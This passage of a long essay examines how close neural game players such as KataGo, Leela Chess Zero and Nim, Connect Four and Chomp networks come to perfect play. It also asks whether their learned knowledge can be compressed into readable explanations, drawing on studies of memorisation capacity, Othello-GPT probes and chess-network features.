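The often-quoted success rate of 90.8% comes from a different test, in which KataGo played the winning side against the solver. KataGo won 109 games and lost 11, according to Haque and colleagues' talk. When the solver took the winning side, it won all 120 games. The figure is the share of games in which KataGo kept a half-point win to the end, and one bad move was enough to fail. It doesn't measure how often KataGo finds the right move in Go generally. The starting positions came from only nine problems, and the winning margin in an ordinary game is often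 larger than half a point.

More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller increased it to 102,400 positions per move, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo still hadn't settled on that move after more than 200,000 positions. It put White's chance of winning below 40%, although White can force a win.

Berlekamp and Wolfe's theory handles such positions by comparing the exact values of moves in separate regions. Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo's network has not learned those values. The network often rates a simple capture above a slightly more valuable move elsewhere.

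Trained networks can also lack knowledge that human beginners learn. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that ELF OpenGo, another AlphaZero-style program, often misplayed ladders. The study also analyses 83 problems that exact solvers have settled on the full 19×19 board, so tests need not be limited to late endgames. Superhuman Go programs have also lost to unusual play. Programs trained to attack KataGo beat it in over 97% of games, even when it used some search. By 2024, retraining had blocked the known attacks but not newly trained ones.

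### Champions and experts at Nim

In Nim, the nim-sum gives a perfect move in every position, so a network's failure can't be due to the lack of a short rule. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim and distinguished two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, often by steering the game into familiar positions. An expert finds a best move in every legal position. These levels correspond roughly to a weak and a strong solution.

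One of their examples is a game with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. A player can become a champion by memorising a good opening move and a few replies. To become an expert, the player must be able to tell whether an odd or even number of single counters remains, whichever heaps they are in.

Their experiments used games with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time. It received each counter as a 1 and each removed counter as a 0, with markers between heaps, and it produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. As in AlphaZero, the program played against itself, and the network learned to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results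 of the games. The search used 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move for five, six and seven heaps respectively.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy in judging who wins | Choice of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | weaker |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | almost the same as random |

The program's rating against its own earlier versions rose during training in all three games. With seven heaps, it rose for a long time before levelling off, even though the network's judgement of positions remained no better than chance. The ratings alone would not have revealed this failure.

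Even the five-heap player was not an expert. It gave the winning opening move a probability of 97.9%, but with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the last heap, which loses. The only winning move there is to take seven from that heap, and the search had not found it after four million simulations. With seven heaps, the same amount of search found none of the three winning opening moves.

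Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments to find the cause. They first replaced the network with lookup tables for the five-heap game and kept the rest of the training the same. The table of moves reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's, but the table of values did about as well as the network. They then changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

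This suggests that parity was a large part of the problem. It doesn't explain everything, since even the lookup tables stopped at around 80%. Zhou and Riis used one kind of network and fairly little search, and they say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style methods can never master Nim.

Parity can cause errors in chess networks too. Zhou and Riis constructed a pawn ending that imitates a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. Searching only three positions corrected this error.

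### A network can hold the rule

A neural network is perfectly able to represent the nim-sum. Many networks are built from a unit called ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For two binary digits a and b, Garrido Merchán uses the identity

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1),

where XOR is 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1. If both are 1, for example, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. This is the calculation that the nim-sum performs in each column. Using it, the language model wrote a network of 4,323 parameters that plays three-heap Nim perfectly from every position. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.)

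Training may still fail to find such weights. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) avoided the difficulties of self-play by training networks on a million Nim positions with every winning move correctly marked. Each position had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with the heap sizes given in binary. A small network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, however long it trained.

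A second network, which also saw the previous position, reached more than 99.9%. In this data, the previous position always had a nim-sum of zero, so the opponent's last move determined the new nim-sum. The network only had to compare one heap's size before and after that move, instead of combining all 20 heaps. It therefore learned to stay on a winning path, but not to judge an arbitrary position.

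It also learned in stages. After 23 passes through the data, it chose a winning move 54% of the time, and nearly all of its mistakes were in the lowest binary digit only. Further training corrected that digit. These figures come from one training run, so another run might progress differently.

Riis also proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and a strict limit on the scale of their weights cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. The trained networks in the experiment have no such limit, so the theorem doesn't explain why the first one failed.

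### Connect Four and Chomp in 2026

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style players for two games described in earlier sections and compared every move in 60 games per setting with an exact solver's choices. In Connect Four, 78.5% of the moves matched, but every game had at least one mismatch, and the first usually came within the first two turns. The solver's scores also reward quick wins and slow losses, so some mismatches may not have changed the result. Other AlphaZero-style programs have beaten a perfect Connect Four solver when moving first, so these results are not a fixed limit of the method.

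In the Chomp games that Kong and colleagues traced on square boards, where the first player has a simple mirroring strategy, the players made the right move on every turn from a winning position. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where no simple rule is known, they made a mistake on the first move of every game. Showing the network previous positions did not help as it had in Nim. A bite in Chomp changes a whole area of the board, so comparing two positions doesn't reveal the winning reply.

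Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training data. On the 10×11 board, all 60 games were perfect, but the network chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 random positions. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it played like a champion in the recorded games but was not an expert. In Connect Four, the extra training raised the match rate only to 84.9% and still produced no perfect games. The study is small, with three training runs per setting, but it shows that self-play can leave a network well short of what it can learn from correct answers.

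### How much of a table could a network memorise?

In 2025 John Morris and colleagues measured how much GPT-style language models can memorise. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search has 270 million parameters and a similar design. At that rate, it could memorise

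270,000,000 × 3.6 ≈ 970 million bits,

or about 116 mebibytes. The table below compares this with the value files of the Syzygy endgame tables, assuming that nothing compresses them further than Syzygy does.

| Pieces | Size of value files (bits) | Parameters needed | Size relative to the network's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 880 million | 3.3 times |
| 6 | 590 billion | 160 billion | 600 times |
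| 7 | more than 74 trillion | more than 20 trillion | more than 75,000 times |

The tables for three and four pieces together take only one or two mebibytes, so a network of this size could memorise them with less than 2% of its capacity. We therefore can't infer from Leela's good results with four pieces whether similar networks could play perfectly with seven.

The network's exact capacity doesn't matter much for the seven-piece tables. If every parameter were a 32-bit number and the network used every bit, it could hold 8.6 billion bits. That is enough for the five-piece tables, but the seven-piece tables are about 8,500 times larger than that capacity. This comparison also understates the gap, because the network has to play the rest of chess as well and, if it answers in one step, can't look up captures as Syzygy does.

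The assumption about compression is the weakest part of the estimate, because a network can learn rules instead of memorising results, as Garrido Merchán's Nim network shows. To fit all the seven-piece values into 970 million bits, the rules and exceptions together would have to average one bit for every 440,000 positions, while Syzygy uses at least one bit for every six.

Storing good moves instead of values would not avoid the problem, because a perfect policy that makes progress also determines the values. A small perfect policy would therefore be a much shorter description of the table than Syzygy's, although looking up a value might be slow.

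However, lack of space can't explain all the failures in Nim and Chomp. A table of the winner from each position in five-heap Nim takes 3,840 bits, and the six-heap table takes 46,080. Zhou and Riis's network had more than 65,000 weights in its recurrent layer alone, so even at one bit per weight it had room for either table. The 10×11 Chomp board has about 353,000 positions, and a table of their results would fit in 44 kilobytes.

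### An aircraft table that became a small network

Networks can save a lot of space when approximate answers are good enough. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a table that tells a drone when to turn away from another aircraft. For each of 120 million situations, the table scores five options, which are to carry on or to turn left or right at one of two rates. Engineers had already cut the table's size by a factor of 180, but it still took more than two gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

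Julian and colleagues replaced the table with a network of about 600,000 parameters, which takes 2.4 megabytes. The network's output differed from the table's action in 2.02% of situations, or about 2.4 million. The outputs of decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table's more than 6% of the time.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. It also gave fewer unnecessary changes of direction. The table covers only certain distances, angles and speeds, and the system used the nearest entry for anything in between. The network's smoother output probably filled these gaps better. The network was 50 times slower at first, but the researchers fixed this by dividing the work among 45 smaller networks.

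The scores mostly change gradually as the aircraft move, which makes them easy to approximate. One penalty in the table began abruptly at a certain predicted distance between the aircraft, and the networks reproduced it badly. Julian and colleagues took the penalty out of the training data and added it back afterwards with a formula, which reduced near-collisions in simulation. With one more change to the training, the smaller networks had slightly fewer near-collisions than an updated version of the table but reversed the direction of a turn more often.

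Chess results often change abruptly when a single piece moves one square, so a network can't rely on this kind of smoothness. Small errors also matter less in collision avoidance, because the two best options often have similar scores. In chess, a move that worsens the result loses at least half a point against a perfect opponent.

The saving is much smaller if the network must reproduce every recommendation exactly. A list of the 2.4 million exceptions and their correct actions would take about 2.7 megabytes with efficient coding, bringing the total with the network to roughly 5 megabytes. An uncompressed table of the recommended actions without their scores would take about 35 megabytes. The network and its exceptions would be about seven times smaller than that table, whereas the approximate network alone is nearly a thousand times smaller than the full table of scores.

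## What incompressible strategies would mean for readable world models

The strongest players of chess and Go are imperfect, and their networks fit on an ordinary disk. Both facts matter for a pessimistic argument about interpretability, which goes as follows:

1. A very strong player approximates perfect play.
2. Perfect play that answers quickly has no short description.
3. A faithful account of a very strong player is therefore long.
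4. A readable world model would be a short, faithful account of the player, so nobody will find one in a very strong network.

The conclusion doesn't follow, but part of the worry survives when we repair the argument.

### From perfect play to strong play

How close strong players come to perfect play depends on the position. Leela Chess Zero rarely goes wrong with four pieces on the board, whereas KataGo often failed in solved Go endings. Nobody can count the mistakes on a full chessboard, but *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, enough to beat Stockfish in elite computer tournaments. A player with a 100-point lead scores about 64%, so the older version evidently had room to improve.

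Even a player that nearly always agrees with perfect play can have a much shorter description. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, has a network of 47 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up 1.5 billion bits, and together with the code that runs them they describe the player completely. If any program that played Go perfectly and fast needed at least 10^20 bits, it would follow that Leela Zero doesn't play perfectly, but its network would be no larger. The length of a description of perfect play therefore sets no lower limit on the length of a description of an actual player.

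A short rule for perfect play might not describe a network trained to play the game. The nim-sum gives every winning move in Nim, but it doesn't predict which moves a badly trained Nim network will get wrong.

The claim that fast perfect play in chess or Go needs a long description is also unproven, though plausible. The results from complexity theory concern boards of growing size and depend on unproved assumptions, and the sizes of endgame files show only how far particular compressors can shrink the data.

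A better version of the pessimistic argument does not depend on perfect play. A network like Leela Zero, with 47 million parameters, might store a huge number of unrelated facts about its game. Any faithful account of the network would then be long, however well it plays. Leela Zero's parameters take up 188 megabytes, enough space for 31 million words of plain text, or about 300 long books.

### Knowing everything the best Go program knows

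In 2021 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan set the challenge of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. KataGo was the best public program at the time, but the challenge applied to whichever program was currently best, so the work would have to keep up with new versions.

Someone who succeeded could work out, without running the program, how it would react to an opponent who copied its moves. They could also write a new program that played the same way, without copying the numbers in the network. Filan would let people use a computer if they had written the software themselves, and expected the work to take at least ten person-years.

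A commenter, interstice, thought it was probably impossible to write an equally good program from scratch. Much of what the network has learned could be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that predicts the winner. The weights are whichever numbers predict best, so they need not follow any pattern.

At eight bits each, those weights would take only 20 kilobytes, so length isn't the main problem. But a reader couldn't add up 20,000 terms during a game, or explain why one feature counts for more than another. The weights fall outside Michie's human window for the same reasons as a printed table of moves.

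The same commenter asked what it could mean to understand a chess endgame table fully, beyond understanding the algorithm that built it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that endgame tables are an easy case if the goal is "lazy". To meet that goal, people need either a system that can answer any question about what the program knows or an object, possibly gigantic, whose individual parts a person can read. An endgame table qualifies because each entry is a plain statement, such as "this position is a win for White".

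People can also test parts of such an object without reading the rest, for example by comparing a table entry with the entries one move away. But a table of results doesn't explain the ideas behind its defence, which is what Berliner and Day asked Thompson about. A network's raw weights don't meet even the lazy standard, because a single weight isn't a statement about Go. Somebody would first have to translate the weights into parts that mean something.

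Another commenter, Nisan, asked whether the program's knowledge would fit into a one-year training course for professional players. The course could leave out anything in the network that isn't knowledge and build on concepts professionals already have.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain about two bits per second of study, so a professional would retain about 14 million bits from 2,000 hours of such a course. If Leela Zero's network stored 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, it would hold about 170 million bits, twelve times as much. Both figures are rough, and professionals may already know much of what the network knows. But unless the network's knowledge compresses well, the course could cover only part of it.

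Some of the disagreement was about the word "know". Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, compared the network's knowledge of Go to a dog's knowledge of running, which nobody could easily turn into a list of statements. Filan would have accepted statements of the form "in situation y, it is a good idea to do x". Ngo thought that writing such statements for every instinct would amount to reviving the old project of programming intelligence by hand. Shapiro's weeks of work on a single four-piece ending suggest how much labour that would take.

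### How short can an explanation be?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for formal limits on explanations. Rao treats a system f and its explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs, and measures the length of each by its Kolmogorov complexity K. The central theorem is that

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x,

where c is a constant. The proof is very short. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not have needed a longer one.

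The theorem is correct but rules out very little. The explanation might be wrong about only one Go position out of 10^170. Because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time, the theorem also allows a minimax program as an explanation of perfect chess, and the training code with its random seed as an explanation of a self-taught network.

The same proof works with a time limit. Suppose no program shorter than s bits can reproduce a network's moves in one second each. Then any explanation shorter than s bits that can be used to predict each move within a second must get at least one move wrong. This version is closer to what a reader with limited time needs to know, but nobody has calculated s for a strong network.

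An explanation can be shorter if it may make mistakes. The hardest case is a table of random yes-or-no entries, which has no patterns to use. According to information theory, an explanation that may get a share e of the entries wrong needs about

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

of the table's full length. If a quarter of the entries may be wrong, 19% of the length is enough. If only one in a hundred may be wrong, the explanation needs 92%. Rao asserts that even explanations almost as long as a random table must get a quarter of it wrong, but the proof supports this only up to about 18% of the table's length.

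Chess isn't random, so it should be easier to approximate than this. Still, if a strong player's knowledge includes many facts with no pattern, an account of it that is right 99% of the time may not be much shorter than a complete one.

Another option is to explain one position or a group of similar positions at a time, as WeakC4's diagrams do for Connect Four. Rao gives favorable bounds for local explanations of smooth functions, but they don't apply to chess results, which change too abruptly between similar positions.

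An explanation could also be limited to the positions that are likely to come up. Rao's framework allows for this by averaging errors over a chosen distribution of inputs, so a mistake about a position that never occurs adds nothing to the average. But in a game, the opponent has some control over which positions occur. The programs trained to beat KataGo won by steering into positions that ordinary games rarely reach.

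### A readable world model with a search attached

The most serious flaw in the pessimistic argument is the assumption that a world model must describe the whole player. For most board games, a programmer can write the world model in a few hundred lines of code, even if judging positions well takes a lot of knowledge.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built players on this principle. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game's rules and records of five games played at random. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position after each move and detects the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the program's output with the recorded games, and the model revised its code when a test failed. A standard tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations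 per move.

The model wrote correct programs for all five games in which nothing is hidden from the players, including Connect Four and a new variant of chess. A search using these programs played about as well as the same search using the true rules, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The method did worse on gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring, where the programs correctly predicted fewer than 80% of the test transitions.

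A person can read every line of such a player's world model, so a player can be strong and still have a readable world model. But its strength comes from the search, and the moves it selects are hard to predict, as with the tiny minimax program.

A small error in a short world model can also do a lot of damage. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, left one rule out of a game on a 5×5 board. The rule awards the win on material if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

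A program without the rule passed every test on random games and was at least 98% accurate on the positions that the search visited. It nevertheless scored only 40.4% against a player with the full rules, while two players with the full rules were almost exactly even. Aguilar Martín notes that if a rule comes up in a share r of random games, the chance that N games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.025 and only five games, this is 88%. The language models reliably coded rules they had read, but more examples did not help them infer the missing rule.

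The same thing could happen to a researcher who writes down a network's world model and checks it on random positions. The description might match the network on almost every position and still omit something that decides games between strong players.

### The board inside an Othello network

Even if a game's rules are short, a network that learns from examples need not store them in their short form. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a 25-million-parameter network similar in design to a language model. It learned to predict legal Othello moves from 20 million random games, which it received only as lists of moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board.

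Researchers used probes to test whether the network keeps track of the board anyway. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the contents of a square, from a network's internal activity. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes in 2023 to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time. More complicated probes reduced the error to between 1.7% and 4.6% in the deeper layers.

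Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled each square by whether it was empty, held a disc of the player to move, or held one of the opponent's. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards. The information was already in the network, but researchers could read it easily only once they described it with the right concept. When they altered the activity that the probes were reading, the network's predicted moves changed, so it was using this representation. The network learned the representation in training, because the probes fail on an untrained network.

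We can therefore describe in one sentence what the network tracks, but how it computes the board is much messier. Later researchers found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, responds when a disc has just landed on A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. It then helps mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

Singh and colleagues tried to find such rules automatically. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using facts about the board and at most four tests on any path. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). When they replaced these well-explained neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

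They also switched off neurons that seemed to recognise a particular pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of cases. The neurons seem to implement the rules, but the small effect suggests that other parts of the network also contribute.

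A tree of this depth can have 15 tests, so the 913 trees may contain up to 13,700 tests. These trees cover less than half the neurons in one of the network's eight layers. The rule that a move must trap a line of enemy discs takes one sentence, so the network's version of the rules of Othello seems to be far longer than the rules themselves.

Othello-GPT's world model also has gaps. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves is low early in the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58.

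A similar network trained on championship games has a worse problem. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that it predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly illegal games. A network can score almost perfectly on legal moves and board probes in typical games without having a coherent world model.

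### Look-ahead and concepts in chess networks

Othello-GPT learned only which moves are legal, while a chess network also has to evaluate how good they are. Researchers can explain less of what the chess network does.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for planning inside Leela Chess Zero's network, run without its external search. They chose puzzles that have one best line and are hard to solve without looking ahead. Interfering with the network's activity on the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity, with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela rates a single line as best. These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in such positions, but they don't show how much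 of its ordinary play depends on looking ahead.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, though how much it does so varies greatly from one position to another.

Understanding the look-ahead may not be enough to predict the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solution the network finds partway through its layers and then abandons. The look-ahead still works, but other preferences learned in training override it.

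Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attempted a broader account in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke Leela's computation into features, patterns of activity that ideally each represent one idea. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for individual neurons.

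The researchers also wrote exact rules for some of the features. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the feature.

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
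| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A threat by the enemy queen to mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The rules for pawns and simple captures fit much better than the tactical ones. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the low recall to features that respond to only part of an idea, which makes the rules for those features too broad. A complete account would then need several features for one tactical concept, each with its own conditions.

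The features can still help explain individual mistakes. In one position, White can checkmate at once by taking on h7 with the queen. Leela's network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. The researchers traced the features involved and linked the low probability to too much weight on defence around the pawn on g2. Christiano's lazy standard allows this sort of local explanation, but we can't judge from one case how much of Leela's play such explanations could cover.

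In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested explanations of chess moves without looking inside a network. They asked language models to write motifs, such as "the player has a dangerous passed pawn", as small programs that return true or false for a position. The motifs had to distinguish continuations where the engine's best move kept an advantage from continuations where a weaker move lost it. Each motif's score was its lowest accuracy across three groups of unseen positions, so a motif that was always true would score zero.

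Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly. Many of the motifs relied on accidental details, such as which squares the queens stood on. Press and Golubev then had the models collect motifs that were more common in winning than in losing positions, and selected from those. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models.

Picking the best motif for each position in hindsight, from all eight models' selections, would have scored 66%. So much of the difficulty is knowing which idea matters in a given position, which is also a large part of playing chess well. Titled players preferred the explanations based on collected motifs in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the margin of error includes an even split. The motifs describe what is good about a move, but the engine may have found the move in a completely different way.

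In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people concepts extracted from AlphaZero. They kept the concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts and then did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

This is encouraging for a course like Nisan's, because even top players learned something new from examples. But the researchers selected teachable concepts and worked with only four players, so their results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

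### Ladders and eyes in Go

Researchers have made less progress with Go networks, including those Filan had in mind. One project studied how Leela Zero handles ladders. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group of stones diagonally across the board and captures it at the edge, unless a stone already in the group's path saves it. A single channel, a grid of numbers with one entry for each point on the board, was overwhelmingly important for detecting stones that would save the group.

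That is a clear result, but it covers one skill in a network of 40 blocks with 256 channels each. The researchers thought the methods available at the time almost certainly could not produce a general account of how the whole network works.

Go networks can also misjudge something as basic as whether a group of stones is safe. A group is safe if it has two eyes, which are separate enclosed points that the opponent can't fill. David Wu, KataGo's author, suspects that the networks count eyes by passing partial counts along connected stones. If the stones form a ring, a network might count the same eye more than once and treat a doomed group as safe. Wu saw this misjudgement in all four independently trained programs that he tested.

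The programs trained to attack KataGo exploited large ring-shaped groups like these. If Wu is right, someone who understood how the network counts eyes could have predicted the weakness before any program found it. Filan's challenge was partly about learning to foresee how a program will respond to a new strategy. In this case, a short account of one mechanism would have been useful, whether or not perfect Go has a short description.
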